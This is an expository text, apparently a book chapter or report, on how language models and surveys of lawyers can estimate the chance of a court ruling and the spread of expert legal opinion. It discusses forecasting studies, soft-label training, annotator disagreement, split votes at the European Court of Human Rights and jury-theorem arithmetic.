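Most developers would start with a general chatbot rather than train a specialist. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested three leading 2024 models on 500 federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. A language model summarised each case in five paragraphs, changed the names, and presented both parties' best arguments with equal strength. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, with settings that should make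 the answers as repeatable as possible.

| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that two of the models did slightly better than chance and one did worse, but even that is doubtful. They calculate a margin of error of about one percentage point by treating each model's 10,000 answers as independent evidence, although the 20 answers to each question mostly repeat each other. Based on the 500 questions instead, the margin is closer to four points, and all three results are compatible with chance. The models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, so something influenced them that did not influence the courts, possibly a slant in the summaries.

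A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model gave to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The weight given to each argument differed between the two answers. The models were also unstable on largely different questions, so instability depends more on the model than on how unclear the law is. If a model predicts the same ruling 14 times out of 20, a developer can't treat that as a 70% probability of the ruling without checking such estimates against real outcomes.

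The test deliberately used only cases that had split a panel of judges, so even a good forecaster might score little above 50%. The prompt also asked which party "should prevail", so the researchers were scoring the models' opinions as if they were forecasts. Newer models may be more consistent and accurate, but an AI adviser that answers the same question "breach" one day and "no breach" the next is unreliable whichever training target its developer chose. Averaging many runs makes the answers more stable, but they can still be wrong.

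### The 2025 term

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued in the 2025 term. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but the usual measures overstated the models' skill. Much of their success at predicting individual justices came from knowing how the Court usually splits between liberals and conservatives. The models predicted that split too often, particularly in politically prominent cases that the justices decided on narrow, technical grounds.

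This fits Stiglitz's results, in which the model did very well on 6–3 decisions in the 2024 term, many of which followed ideological lines, and poorly on 7–2 decisions. A forecaster that relies on ideology will do well in a term with many ideological splits. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) instead builds a profile of each justice from earlier opinions, with 14 tendencies in how the justice approaches legal questions, and asks models to predict the justice's answer with and without the profile.

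A single correct prediction proves little, as one case from the term shows. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police had used a warrant to collect location records from mobile phones near a crime. After the oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants. National Law Review published an experiment in which three commercial legal AI products received the same case materials. All three predicted a reversal in Chatrie's favour, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. Feldman reports that the Court held 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search. The products predicted the direction correctly when reporters had not, but guessing "reverse" in every case would also have given the right direction here.

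People now also bet on rulings. Traders on the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi staked more than $10 million on whether the Supreme Court would uphold President Trump's tariffs. The price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens can be read as the event's probability. The contract on the tariffs being upheld traded at about 40 cents on the morning of the oral argument in November 2025 and settled near 25 cents after the hearing. Its price had hardly moved when the two sides filed their briefs, which is another sign that forecasters learn a lot from the justices' questions. The Court ruled against the tariffs in February 2026. A 25% forecast of an event that didn't happen is reasonable, but measuring calibration takes many cases. Markets also need enough interested traders, so one is unlikely to open for a dispute over a $40 commission.

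*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested whether five models could state sensible probabilities on 300 Kalshi questions. The questions all closed after the models' training data ended and covered subjects such as sport, politics and business, but there was no category for law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 69% of the time, with an average calibration error of 0.12. Its Brier score of 0.227 was only slightly better than the 0.24 it would have scored by always stating the base rate.

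GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.395, probably because it gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, when the prompt asked for its confidence that the answer was "yes". It gave a figure below 50% only once, but it must have answered "no" to many questions, because it was right 65% of the time and only 40% of the correct answers were "yes". A developer who asks a model for the probability of a breach ruling could get the wrong figure for the same reason.

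### Rewarding a model for matching the court

The models above learned from labels or answered without special training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program can score a predicted ruling by comparing it with court records. *JPO* (2026) does this for criminal judgments, adding up points for the correct format, statutory articles, charges and sentence length. For the articles, it multiplies the share of predicted articles that the court applied by the share of the court's articles that the model predicted. If the court applied one article and the model predicts that article and a wrong one, this part of the reward is 1/2 × 1, or 0.5. A predicted sentence length earns partial credit according to how close it is to the court's.

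*LegalEvolver* (2026) trains an agent on Chinese criminal judgments and lets it make up to ten searches with legal research tools before it answers. The agent is rewarded for matching the court and for scoring well under a written scoring guide, or rubric. Removing the rubric rewards lowered its scores by between one and two points. *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning, on Indian judgments with feedback from another AI model, but its model did worse than ordinary supervised models.

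These systems predict which charge applies and how long the sentence will be, which is some distance from asking whether conduct was lawful. Their kind of reward would also be a poor way to learn a ruling probability. Suppose that courts find breach in 80% of cases like the fund recommendation, and that the model earns 1 point for naming the court's answer and 0 otherwise. If it says "breach" with probability q, its average reward is

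0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards always saying "breach", just as majority-vote labels do. If the model instead states a probability and is rewarded with 1 minus its Brier score, the best answer is 0.8. The developer can keep using reinforcement learning, but has to reward honest probabilities instead of correct guesses.

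### From the Supreme Court to a fund recommendation

It is unclear how far these results carry over to an ordinary fiduciary dispute, partly because the predicted event is different. A forecast of "reverse" can be correct without settling whether the firm breached its duty, and this would have happened in the Commonwealth case.

Supreme Court forecasters also benefit from knowing which nine people will vote and having years of their votes to study. A dispute over fund fees goes to one district judge among many, who may never have decided a similar case. Because the ruling probability averages over the court's judges, skill at forecasting particular judges doesn't help. Party politics probably also explains less about rulings on fund fees than about Supreme Court rulings.

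Stiglitz's figures for "economic activity", the reported category closest to investment advice, are discouraging. The model got 12 of 16 cases right, but the detailed scores show that it predicted a reversal in all 16.

Other differences should make lower courts easier to predict. The Supreme Court takes questions on which lower courts disagree, and it can change the rule when it decides them. District judges have to follow precedent, and many of the disputes before them have a clear answer. Stiglitz sees the federal appeals courts as a promising next step because they decide more cases than the Supreme Court and are more tightly bound by precedent, but also worries that accurate forecasts could stall the development of the law.

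Tests on lower courts and other tribunals do not yet show this advantage. Models had only modest scores when Medvedeva and colleagues used them to forecast European Court rulings from early summaries, and when Watson and colleagues used them to predict employment claims. These scores are not comparable with the percentage of Supreme Court cases predicted correctly, but they do not suggest that ordinary disputes are easy to predict.

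A developer would also need the base rate for the particular kind of dispute. If courts find breach in 80% of cases like the running example, a program that always printed "breach" would come within two points of Stiglitz's 82% without learning anything about disclosure.

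## How is the spread of expert opinion measured and learned?

A developer can measure the opinion share even where no court will rule, but the result depends on which lawyers answer, how many there are and exactly what the developer asks them.

### Who counts as an expert?

For *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?* (2023), Martínez and Tobia emailed 3,246 professors at fifty highly ranked US law schools. Of these, 555 (17%) took part, and another 112 people joined through a public link. The sample is large but includes few experts on the AI adviser's recommendation. Only 29 of the roughly 580 who listed their specialities named securities regulation, the field that covers investment advisers. Including specialists in trusts and company law, who also work with fiduciary duties, would enlarge the group, but many of them may know little about how advisers disclose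 commissions.

Professors are also an imperfect substitute for practising lawyers. *The Legal Academy's Ideological Uniformity* (2018) used political donations to estimate that 15% of law professors are conservative, compared with 35% of lawyers. This difference affects the opinion share wherever legal views correlate with politics. Martínez and Tobia found that 17% of professors endorsed originalism, the theory that judges should give the US Constitution its original meaning. Conservatives were much more likely to endorse it (a correlation of 0.505), so a survey of practitioners would probably have found more support. For the unread disclosure link, a lawyer's politics may matter less than whether they usually represent investors or investment firms.

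### How many lawyers are enough?

The standard error of about 0.15 for a six-to-four split comes from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of lawyers picked at random and p is the share of them who find a breach. If only 40% of all fiduciary lawyers would find a breach, a random group of ten would still produce six or more "breach" answers 17% of the time. A six-to-four split is therefore weak evidence even of which side has the majority.

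| Lawyers asked | 95% margin of error if 60% find a breach |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 percentage points |
| 50 | 14 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 369 | 5 |

Martínez and Tobia calculate that they needed 369 answers to represent about 9,500 full-time US law professors to within five percentage points. Getting 369 specialists to label each of several thousand training examples is impractical. Training doesn't require that many answers per example, because the model learns from similar cases together and the errors in their labels partly cancel out. A developer with a budget for 10,000 answers will usually do better to spread them over a few thousand cases than to collect 369 answers on each of 27 cases.

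For testing, it makes sense to keep a small set of cases and ask many lawyers about each one, because with only a few lawyers even a perfect model will appear to be wrong. If the true share of lawyers who hold a view is 0.6 and a developer checks the model against ten lawyers, a perfect model will appear to be wrong by 12 percentage points on average. With five lawyers, the apparent error is 17 points.

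The margins in the table also assume that everyone the developer picks will answer. Suppose 17% answer and 60% of them find a breach. The share among everyone asked could be anywhere from 10% to 93%, depending on what the others think. Those extremes are unlikely, but a larger survey with the same response rate would not rule them out.

Survey researchers often correct for missing answers by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Martínez and Tobia considered doing this for gender but could not tell whether to give women's answers more weight or less. Women made up 33% and 31% of their two email samples, while estimates of women's share of law faculty ranged from 26% to 48%. A developer who wanted to weight fiduciary lawyers by the clients they represent would need similar figures about the profession, which may not exist.

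### What the question leaves open

Martínez and Tobia let professors accept a theory, lean towards it, lean against it or reject it. Professors could also answer that it depends, that the question was unclear, that they knew too little, or that there was "no fact of the matter". How a developer counts these other answers changes the measured level of support. On whether the law should treat consent as a mental state, 50% of professors said yes, 29% said no, and 21% chose one of the other answers. Support was 50% of all respondents, or 63% of those who took a side.

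Asked about the AI adviser, some lawyers might say that the answer depends on how prominent the link was. A form that only allows "breach" or "no breach" makes these lawyers choose one. A soft label can include a third category for them, and the developer can use their comments to make the facts clearer.

The wording must also separate the law as it stands from the law as a lawyer would like it to be. When Martínez and Tobia asked whether capital punishment is ever legally permissible anywhere in the United States, 57% of professors said yes and 38% said no, although the Supreme Court has allowed it since 1976. Many of the 38% probably know this and were giving what they think is the correct reading of the Constitution. That is a legitimate opinion about law, but it doesn't tell a client what her legal position is today. A developer can ask lawyers to apply current precedents even where they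 disagree with them, and ask separately whether those precedents are right.

### Four sources of disagreement

The six-to-four split over the fund recommendation could have several causes. The lawyers might disagree about the law, for example about whether a link can ever count as full and fair disclosure. They might agree on the law but draw different conclusions about the facts, such as how likely the client was to open the link. Some might have misread the description, and others might have answered as they would argue for their usual clients.

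Disagreement about facts is the easiest kind to remove. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Dissonance to Insights* that lawyers may assess the facts of a case differently, although earlier research on explaining predicted outcomes relied on a single expert's annotations. A developer can state in the case description that 2% of clients opened the link, so that lawyers don't have to guess how many did. The developer can also ask lawyers separately what probably happened and whether it would be a breach. More evidence may resolve disagreement about what happened, but it won't resolve disagreement about the rule.

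Most law professors seem to accept that some legal disagreements have no single right answer. In the survey, 68% endorsed the view that hard constitutional cases are always indeterminate, and only 11% endorsed the view, close to Dworkin's, that they always have a unique right answer.

Careless answers have a predictable effect on the opinion share. Suppose that a share p of lawyers believe there is a breach, and that each lawyer accidentally gives the opposite of the answer they believe with probability e. The measured share is then

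p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If each lawyer mistakenly gives the wrong answer with probability e = 0.1, a true share of 0.6 is measured as 0.58, which is harmless. But when every lawyer would find a breach, the measured share is 0.90, so a model trained on these labels will be underconfident about clear cases. A developer can estimate e by asking the same lawyers about the same facts a few weeks later. If their mistakes are independent, they will contradict themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), or 18% of the time when e is 0.1.

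Habits of advocacy are harder to detect because they are consistent. Even lawyers with no client in the dispute may lean towards the side they usually represent. A developer could tell some lawyers that they act for the client, others that they act for the firm, and the rest nothing. The differences between their answers would show how much advocacy can move an opinion. Assigning roles would not remove the effect of twenty years spent defending investment firms, and some of that effect is knowledge the developer wants. The developer would do better to record which side each lawyer usually represents and check whether the groups' answers differ.

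### How legal datasets erase disagreement

Most developers of legal datasets have not kept the information needed to measure or learn the spread of expert opinion. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) reviewed how legal machine-learning datasets handled conflicting labels and found that every dataset had removed all traces of them. The accompanying papers often gave little detail about how the final labels were chosen. Users of such a dataset cannot recover soft labels from it.

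In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024) had eight law students, in groups of two or three, mark features of 200 legislative provisions, such as obligations, exceptions and prohibitions. The students first worked alone. The researchers then showed them where they disagreed, without revealing the other students' answers, and let them revise their own. Finally, one of the researchers acted as arbiter and corrected what looked like mistakes.

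Van Dijck and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For prohibitions, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.71 after the students revised their own work and to 0.98 after the arbiter's revisions. The arbiter was supposed to remove errors and leave real disagreements in place. They concluded that the arbiter had more likely applied a personal reading of the guidelines, removing both errors and real disagreements. In the running example, a senior lawyer who treated the four minority answers as errors and changed them to match the majority would raise the opinion share from 0.6 to 1.

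The students also labelled 20 of the provisions twice. One student's two sets of labels for conditional statements agreed no better than chance, with a score of −0.08, although the student's original labels had agreed well with the other two students' labels. Van Dijck and colleagues think the student considered more than one answer justified. That is plausible, but the student relabelled the provisions after finishing all 200, so tiredness could also explain the mismatch. For rights, students were fairly consistent with themselves but agreed less with each other, which looks more like a stable difference of interpretation. This evidence is also weak, because the 20 provisions contained only a few rights.

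The project also shows how much work careful labelling takes. Each student trained for four to eight hours a week over three months, then spent another 30 to 50 hours labelling. Specialist lawyers would need less training in law but would charge far more.

### From shares to individual lawyers

A developer who has kept the individual answers can train on them in several ways. Soft-label training is the simplest and needs no information about the lawyers, but the developer cannot correct an unbalanced panel afterwards. If eight of the ten lawyers usually represent investors, their views are already mixed into the label.

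Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) instead gave each labeller a separate output, in *Dealing with Disagreements*. A shared network converts the text into a list of numbers. A small extra layer for each lawyer j then converts those numbers into q_j, the probability that this lawyer answers "breach". The loss for one case is

L = −Σ a_j [y_j ln q_j + (1 − y_j) ln(1 − q_j)]

Here y_j is 1 if lawyer j answered "breach" and 0 if not, and a_j is 1 if lawyer j labelled the case and 0 if not. Because of a_j, not every lawyer has to label every case. The shared network learns from all the lawyers' answers, while the extra layers learn how each lawyer differs from the rest.

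Rounding each output before averaging can make the opinion share badly wrong. If all ten outputs are 0.6, their average is 0.6, but rounding turns them into ten votes for breach and a share of 1. The method also works poorly for lawyers who have labelled few cases, and the model has no output for a lawyer who joins later.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer choose whose views count by specifying the make-up of a jury. A single model predicts each labeller's answer from the text and information about the labeller, including the groups they belong to. The program repeatedly draws juries with the specified make-up from the labellers, predicts each member's answer and combines the results.

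Suppose the model predicts that 90% of lawyers who represent investors would find a breach, and 30% of those who represent firms. A jury with equal numbers of each gives an opinion share of 0.6. If only a quarter of fiduciary lawyers represent investors, a jury that matches the profession gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.45. The majority now finds no breach, even though the predictions for each group are the same. Jury learning makes the choice of jury visible, but it gives the developer no reason to prefer one jury over another. It also fails if the group information doesn't help predict individual opinions.

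### Predicting individuals with language models

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, called Learning with Disagreements, that tested newer versions of these methods. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four collections of labelled text, none from law. They could predict the distribution of answers, each labeller's own answer, or both. The three best systems overall predicted individual answers first and derived the distribution from them, as Davani and Gordon had done.

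The winning system, Opt-ICL, uses a language model that was further trained on more than 40 datasets containing disagreement, and then on each competition dataset. To predict one person's label, the system puts as many of that person's earlier answers as possible into the prompt, followed by the new text. In tests by its makers, the earlier answers improved its predictions substantially, while demographic information made almost no difference. Age and gender are poor guides to how someone reads a sarcastic remark, but a lawyer's usual clients may be a better guide to the lawyer's view of a disclosure link. A developer should check this before relying on a jury built from such groups.

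The table shows the error in predicting individual labels. For irony and sentence pairs, the error is the share of wrong answers, and for the other two it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the person's rating, as a fraction of the scale.

| What people judged | Labellers | Error if the program always gives the most common answer | Lowest error by any team |
|---|---|---|---|
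| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

Individual answers were hardest to predict for irony, where only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that this was caused by the large number of labellers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data had even more labellers and the winner still reduced the error by about a third.

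In the two collections with the lowest errors, the same four people labeled everything and explained each answer. A developer might therefore prefer a small panel of lawyers who answer hundreds of questions and give reasons. A model can learn more easily from such a panel, but four lawyers are far too few to represent a profession. Reasons can also reveal the answer they support, so the test would have to use lawyers' reasons from earlier cases, not from the case the model is predicting.

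Every labeller in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore do not show how well these systems would predict the labels of a lawyer outside that group, which a developer would need to know to generalize from a panel of lawyers to the whole profession.

The organisers also replaced cross-entropy as the score for predicted distributions. A perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.673 when opinion splits six to four but 0 when it is unanimous, so the scores are hard to compare across cases. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares and is always 0 for a perfect prediction. If the lawyers split 0.6 to 0.4 and the model outputs 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.4. For answers on a scale, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are. It would treat "lean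 towards" as closer to "accept" than to "reject".

These distances suit testing better than training. Suppose a developer trains on one lawyer's answer at a time, and q is the probability the model gives to a breach. The distance is 2(1 − q) when the lawyer answers "breach" and 2q otherwise. If 60% of lawyers find a breach, the average distance is 1.2 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the model would learn the majority answer. Training with cross-entropy would teach it the 60% share instead.

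On the irony data, the best distance was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most common distribution. With yes-or-no labels, the distance counts every difference twice, so the best system's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points. Each item typically had around five labellers, so even a perfect model would have had some of that error.

### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

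Courts that publish their judges' votes provide data on legal disagreement. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the votes in about 11,000 European Court cases. A case can involve several rights, so they counted each combination of a case and an article of the European Convention separately, which gave 17,604 pairs. A program extracted the vote counts from the court's published conclusions.

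The judges split on only about 7% of the pairs. Around 60% of the split votes in seven-judge Chambers were six to one. Xu and colleagues then looked for case features associated with more divided votes. The judges disagreed slightly more when the defendant was a state with a strong democratic reputation. They also seemed to disagree more when the applicant was vulnerable, but the reported test statistic of 1.89 would normally give a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 in the paper. They disagreed slightly less on cases that the court had marked as legally important, possibly because the court prefers to highlight rulings on which its judges agree.

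LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, was trained to predict from the facts of a case whether the court would find a violation of each article the applicant had invoked. One version learned from the court's rulings, and another from soft labels giving the share of judges who voted for a violation, so a six-to-one vote became 0.86. Both were trained on older cases and tested on 1,575 case-article pairs from 2017 to 2019, with results averaged over three training runs.

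The distance between a model's output and the judges' votes is half the total difference between the two distributions. For a yes-or-no question, this is the gap between the model's probability and the share of judges who voted for a violation. If six of seven judges vote for a violation and the model outputs 0.60, the distance is 0.26. The table gives distances in percentage points, and lower is better.

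| Version of the model | All pairs | Unanimous pairs (1,463) | Split pairs (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rulings | 26.23 | 25.10 | 41.03 |
| Trained on soft labels | 25.84 | 24.70 | 40.72 |
| Trained on rulings, then temperature-scaled | 36.60 | 37.23 | 28.28 |

Soft labels reduced the overall distance by 0.39 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting rulings, with its F-score falling from 68.0 to 65.2 out of 100. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model still did not align with the judges' votes.

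This is weak evidence against soft labels in general, because the two versions had almost identical training data. The soft label is the same as the ruling for the 93% of pairs on which the judges were unanimous. A six-to-one vote changes the label by 0.14, so if every split were six to one, the labels would differ by an average of only 0.01. Singh and colleagues found larger gains with photographs and sentence pairs, but they had chosen material on which people often disagree.

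The soft labels did help on split votes in the validation data, where the distance fell from 40.91 to 35.40. The validation cases were slightly earlier than the test cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that the small number of split votes limited how far this gain could carry over, and that some questions that once divided the judges may since have been settled.

### The misleading gain from temperature scaling

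On split votes alone, temperature scaling appears to be the best method by far, with a distance of 28.28. Developers apply this correction after training. The model converts its raw output, a number z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and temperature scaling replaces z with z/t before the conversion. A value of t above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 without changing which answer is more likely.

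Xu and colleagues' procedure selected a t of about 5.5, which turns 0.99 into 0.70 and 0.01 into 0.30. Suppose six of seven judges find a violation and the model outputs 0.01, wrongly predicting none. Scaling reduces the distance between the output and the judges' share from 85 percentage points to 56. If the model correctly outputs 0.99 instead, scaling increases the distance from 13 points to 16. The improvement therefore comes from making confident mistakes less extreme, and the model learns nothing about which cases divide judges.

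On split votes, a constant output of 0.5 would do about as well as the scaled model. It is 36 points away from a six-to-one vote, 21 from a five-to-two vote and 7 from a four-to-three vote. If 60% of split Chamber votes are six to one, its average distance is between 24 and 30 points, depending on how the rest are divided, and the scaled model's is 28.28. On unanimous votes, where a good model should be confident, scaling made the match much worse.

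Temperature scaling did improve calibration against the court's rulings, reducing the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 24 percentage points to 3. A developer who wants the probability of a ruling would therefore keep the scaling, while one who wants the spread of votes would reject it. Xu and colleagues treat the match with the votes as a separate kind of calibration.

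The model also had trouble telling close votes from lopsided ones. Xu and colleagues measured how much reading the facts raised the probability it gave to the correct ruling. The facts raised that probability for unanimous pairs but on average slightly lowered it for split ones, so the model found divided cases harder. Among the split pairs, however, the change in probability had almost no correlation with how evenly the judges had divided (−0.068).

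Judges' votes are only a stand-in for the views of practising lawyers. Judges discuss a case before they vote and may decide that a minor disagreement isn't worth a dissent, so unanimous votes can hide private doubts. A bench of seven is also a small sample, and at the European Court it is an unusual one because it includes a judge from the defendant state. Studies have found that these judges dissent more often than others when the court finds a violation, so some six-to-one votes may reflect that judge's position more than general uncertainty about the law. Unlike judges, ten fiduciary lawyers answering a survey don't decide the case, so converting their split into the chance of a ruling requires further assumptions.

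## How does a split of opinion relate to the chance of a ruling?

The simplest assumption is that judges resemble the lawyers in the survey. Suppose one district judge, as if drawn at random from the profession, hears the case against the investment firm and rules according to her own view. She finds breach with probability 0.6, which equals the share of lawyers who hold that opinion. In the running example, however, the court finds breach 80% of the time. If only one judge decides each case, the court's judges are stricter about linked disclosures than the lawyers are.

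The lawyers' average forecast of the ruling is a third number, and it may match neither of the other two.

### How a majority magnifies a split

Suppose instead that three judges hear the case and each votes for breach with probability 0.6, regardless of how the others vote. All three vote for breach with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, because any of the three could be the dissenter. A majority therefore finds breach with probability 0.216 + 0.432, or 0.648.

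For an odd number of judges n, each voting for breach with probability p, the formula is

P(majority for breach) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here k is the number of votes for breach, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With seven judges, the terms for four, five, six and seven votes are 0.290, 0.261, 0.131 and 0.028, which add up to 0.710. With nine judges, the terms for five to nine votes are 0.251, 0.251, 0.161, 0.060 and 0.010, which add up to 0.733. With seventeen, the terms for nine or more votes add up to 0.801.

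| Judges | Example | Votes are independent | All judges vote together | Even chance that an adverse precedent binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US district court | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 3 | US appeals court panel | 0.648 | 0.600 | 0.324 |
| 7 | Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights | 0.710 | 0.600 | 0.355 |
| 9 | US Supreme Court | 0.733 | 0.600 | 0.367 |
| 17 | Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights | 0.801 | 0.600 | 0.401 |

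The column for independent votes uses the same arithmetic as the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. Condorcet's theorem requires a right answer that exists before the vote, but the table only counts votes for breach, so it holds whether Hart or Dworkin is correct about hard cases.

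A majority vote also magnifies errors in the survey. An opinion share of 0.6 estimated from ten lawyers has a standard error of about 0.15, so the true share could well be 0.45 or 0.75. With nine independent judges, those shares give ruling probabilities of 0.38 and 0.95. A ruling probability calculated this way from a small survey can therefore be far off.

### Judges who share reasons

Judges' votes are rarely independent, even when the judges do not discuss the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists common causes that push votes in the same direction, including shared evidence, shared methods, and heat or noise in the room. If the judges on a bench always agree, the bench is equivalent to a single judge, so the probability of a breach ruling stays at 0.6 whatever its size.

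A precedent can make the majority's view a poor guide to the ruling. Suppose an older decision approved a similar link. The ten lawyers think it does not control this case, and they split six to four on whether the firm breached its duty. But there is an even chance that the bench will treat the decision as binding, in which case every judge votes for the firm. Otherwise, each judge votes independently and finds breach with probability 0.6. For seven judges, the ruling probability is

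0.5 × 0.710 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.355

More judges would not help much. The ruling probability can never exceed 0.5 here, because half the time the precedent decides the case.

Predicting each judge accurately is not enough to calculate this probability. Each judge has a 30% chance of voting for breach. If the seven judges voted independently, the probability of a majority for breach would be 0.126. The correct probability is almost three times as high because the judges' votes depend on the same uncertain question about the precedent.

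Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, measured how far justices' votes are from independent. They compared cases decided between 1953 and 2004 with an artificial "ideal court", made by shuffling the votes within each case. Shuffling keeps the vote count but removes any tendency of particular justices to vote together. Their model predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes and the court's earlier record. It was correct for 83% of votes in the real court and 71% in the ideal one.

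The difference was largest in 5–4 cases, where their model got 77% of votes right and following the majority of the other eight justices got 28%. For each of the five justices in the majority, the other eight are split 4–4, so the rule has to guess at random. It is always wrong for the four in the minority, because the others are split 5–3 against them. Its accuracy is therefore 5/9 × 1/2, or about 28%. The justices evidently vote in stable groups, although this result doesn't establish whether they persuade each other or simply think alike.

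Independent votes would also produce far more dissent than some courts show. If seven judges each independently found breach with probability 0.6, they would be unanimous only 3% of the time, whereas European Court judges were unanimous in about 93% of the votes described earlier. Many of those cases were probably much clearer than the fund recommendation. Still, a six-to-four split among lawyers may not reappear among the judges.

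### Two kinds of even chance

The chance of a ruling also isn't enough to work out how opinion is split. Suppose that a judge drawn at random from some group would find breach with probability 0.5. Every judge might be unsure and equally likely to rule either way, or half might be 99% likely to find breach and the other half 1% likely. A model trained on single rulings should output 0.5 in both cases.

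The opinion share may not distinguish unsure lawyers from evenly split, confident ones either. If they have to answer "breach" or "no breach", about half will choose each in either case. A developer can separate the two cases by asking each lawyer how confident they are that there was a breach. The average answer is 0.5 in both, but unsure lawyers all answer near 0.5, while confident lawyers answer near 0 or 1.

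Repeated rulings can also help show whether judges are unsure or split into confident camps. An unsure judge who decides two materially identical cases independently will give matching rulings half the time. A judge from one of the confident camps will do so 98% of the time, since 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98. The investment firm can use this difference to tell whether it would gain more from clarifying the facts or from finding out which judge will hear the case.

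Political scientists face a similar problem when they measure ideology. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out that a person whose average position is moderate may hold moderate opinions on everything or strong opinions that cancel out. They found strong opinions that cancel out in some language models. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing.

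### Asking for a view and asking for a forecast

In June 2012 the US Supreme Court was about to decide whether Congress could require most Americans to have health insurance. HeraldNet's *Health law is valid but will be overturned, scholars predict* reports a Bloomberg News survey that asked constitutional law professors how the Court should rule and how they expected it to rule. Of the 21 who answered, 19 thought the Court should uphold the requirement if it followed precedent, but only eight predicted that it would uphold it. Another eight called the outcome a toss-up and, despite the headline, only five expected the Court to strike the requirement down.

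Christina Whitman, one of the professors, thought that precedent made the case very easy, but she expected the Court to strike down the requirement because the conservative justices' questions suggested that they were looking for a way to do so. Holmes defined a legal duty as a prediction of what courts will do, so under his definition her view of the law could not differ from her prediction.

The Court upheld the requirement by 5–4. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, it held that Congress could impose the requirement under its power to tax but not under its power to regulate commerce. Lunder and Staman (2012) note in *NFIB v. Sebelius* that many people had not expected this. The result matched the view of most of the professors. But Charles Fried, another respondent, had said that objective observers thought the commerce argument against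 the law was "a lousy argument", and the Court accepted it. A developer who compares views with rulings therefore has to compare them on the same legal question, because the label "upheld" does not record this disagreement.

Forecasters did not do well either. WRVO (2012) reports two surveys, the later of which covered 38 former Supreme Court clerks and 18 lawyers who had argued there. The average estimate of the chance that the Court would strike down the requirement rose from 35% before oral argument to 57% afterwards. The Court upheld it, so the justices' questions had moved forecasters away from the right answer, although we cannot tell from one ruling whether 57% was badly calibrated.

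Most respondents in the later survey expected the Court to strike the requirement down, but the average probability they gave was only 57%. A developer should therefore ask forecasters for probabilities, because yes-or-no predictions, like rounded outputs, leave out how unsure they are.

When lawyers forecast a ruling, they can use knowledge that their own view of the law leaves out. In the precedent example, all ten lawyers could give a breach ruling a probability of 0.355 and still split six to four on whether there was a breach. But forecasting requires knowledge of judges as well as fiduciary law, and the experts' results in the 2002 Supreme Court contest showed that legal knowledge does not guarantee skill at forecasting.

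### Answers that are more popular than expected

Lawyers can also be asked to predict what their colleagues will say. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. Their method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people choose than the group predicted, which can be an answer that only a minority chose.

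Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. On average, people therefore predict a larger share of "yes" answers than there actually is, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

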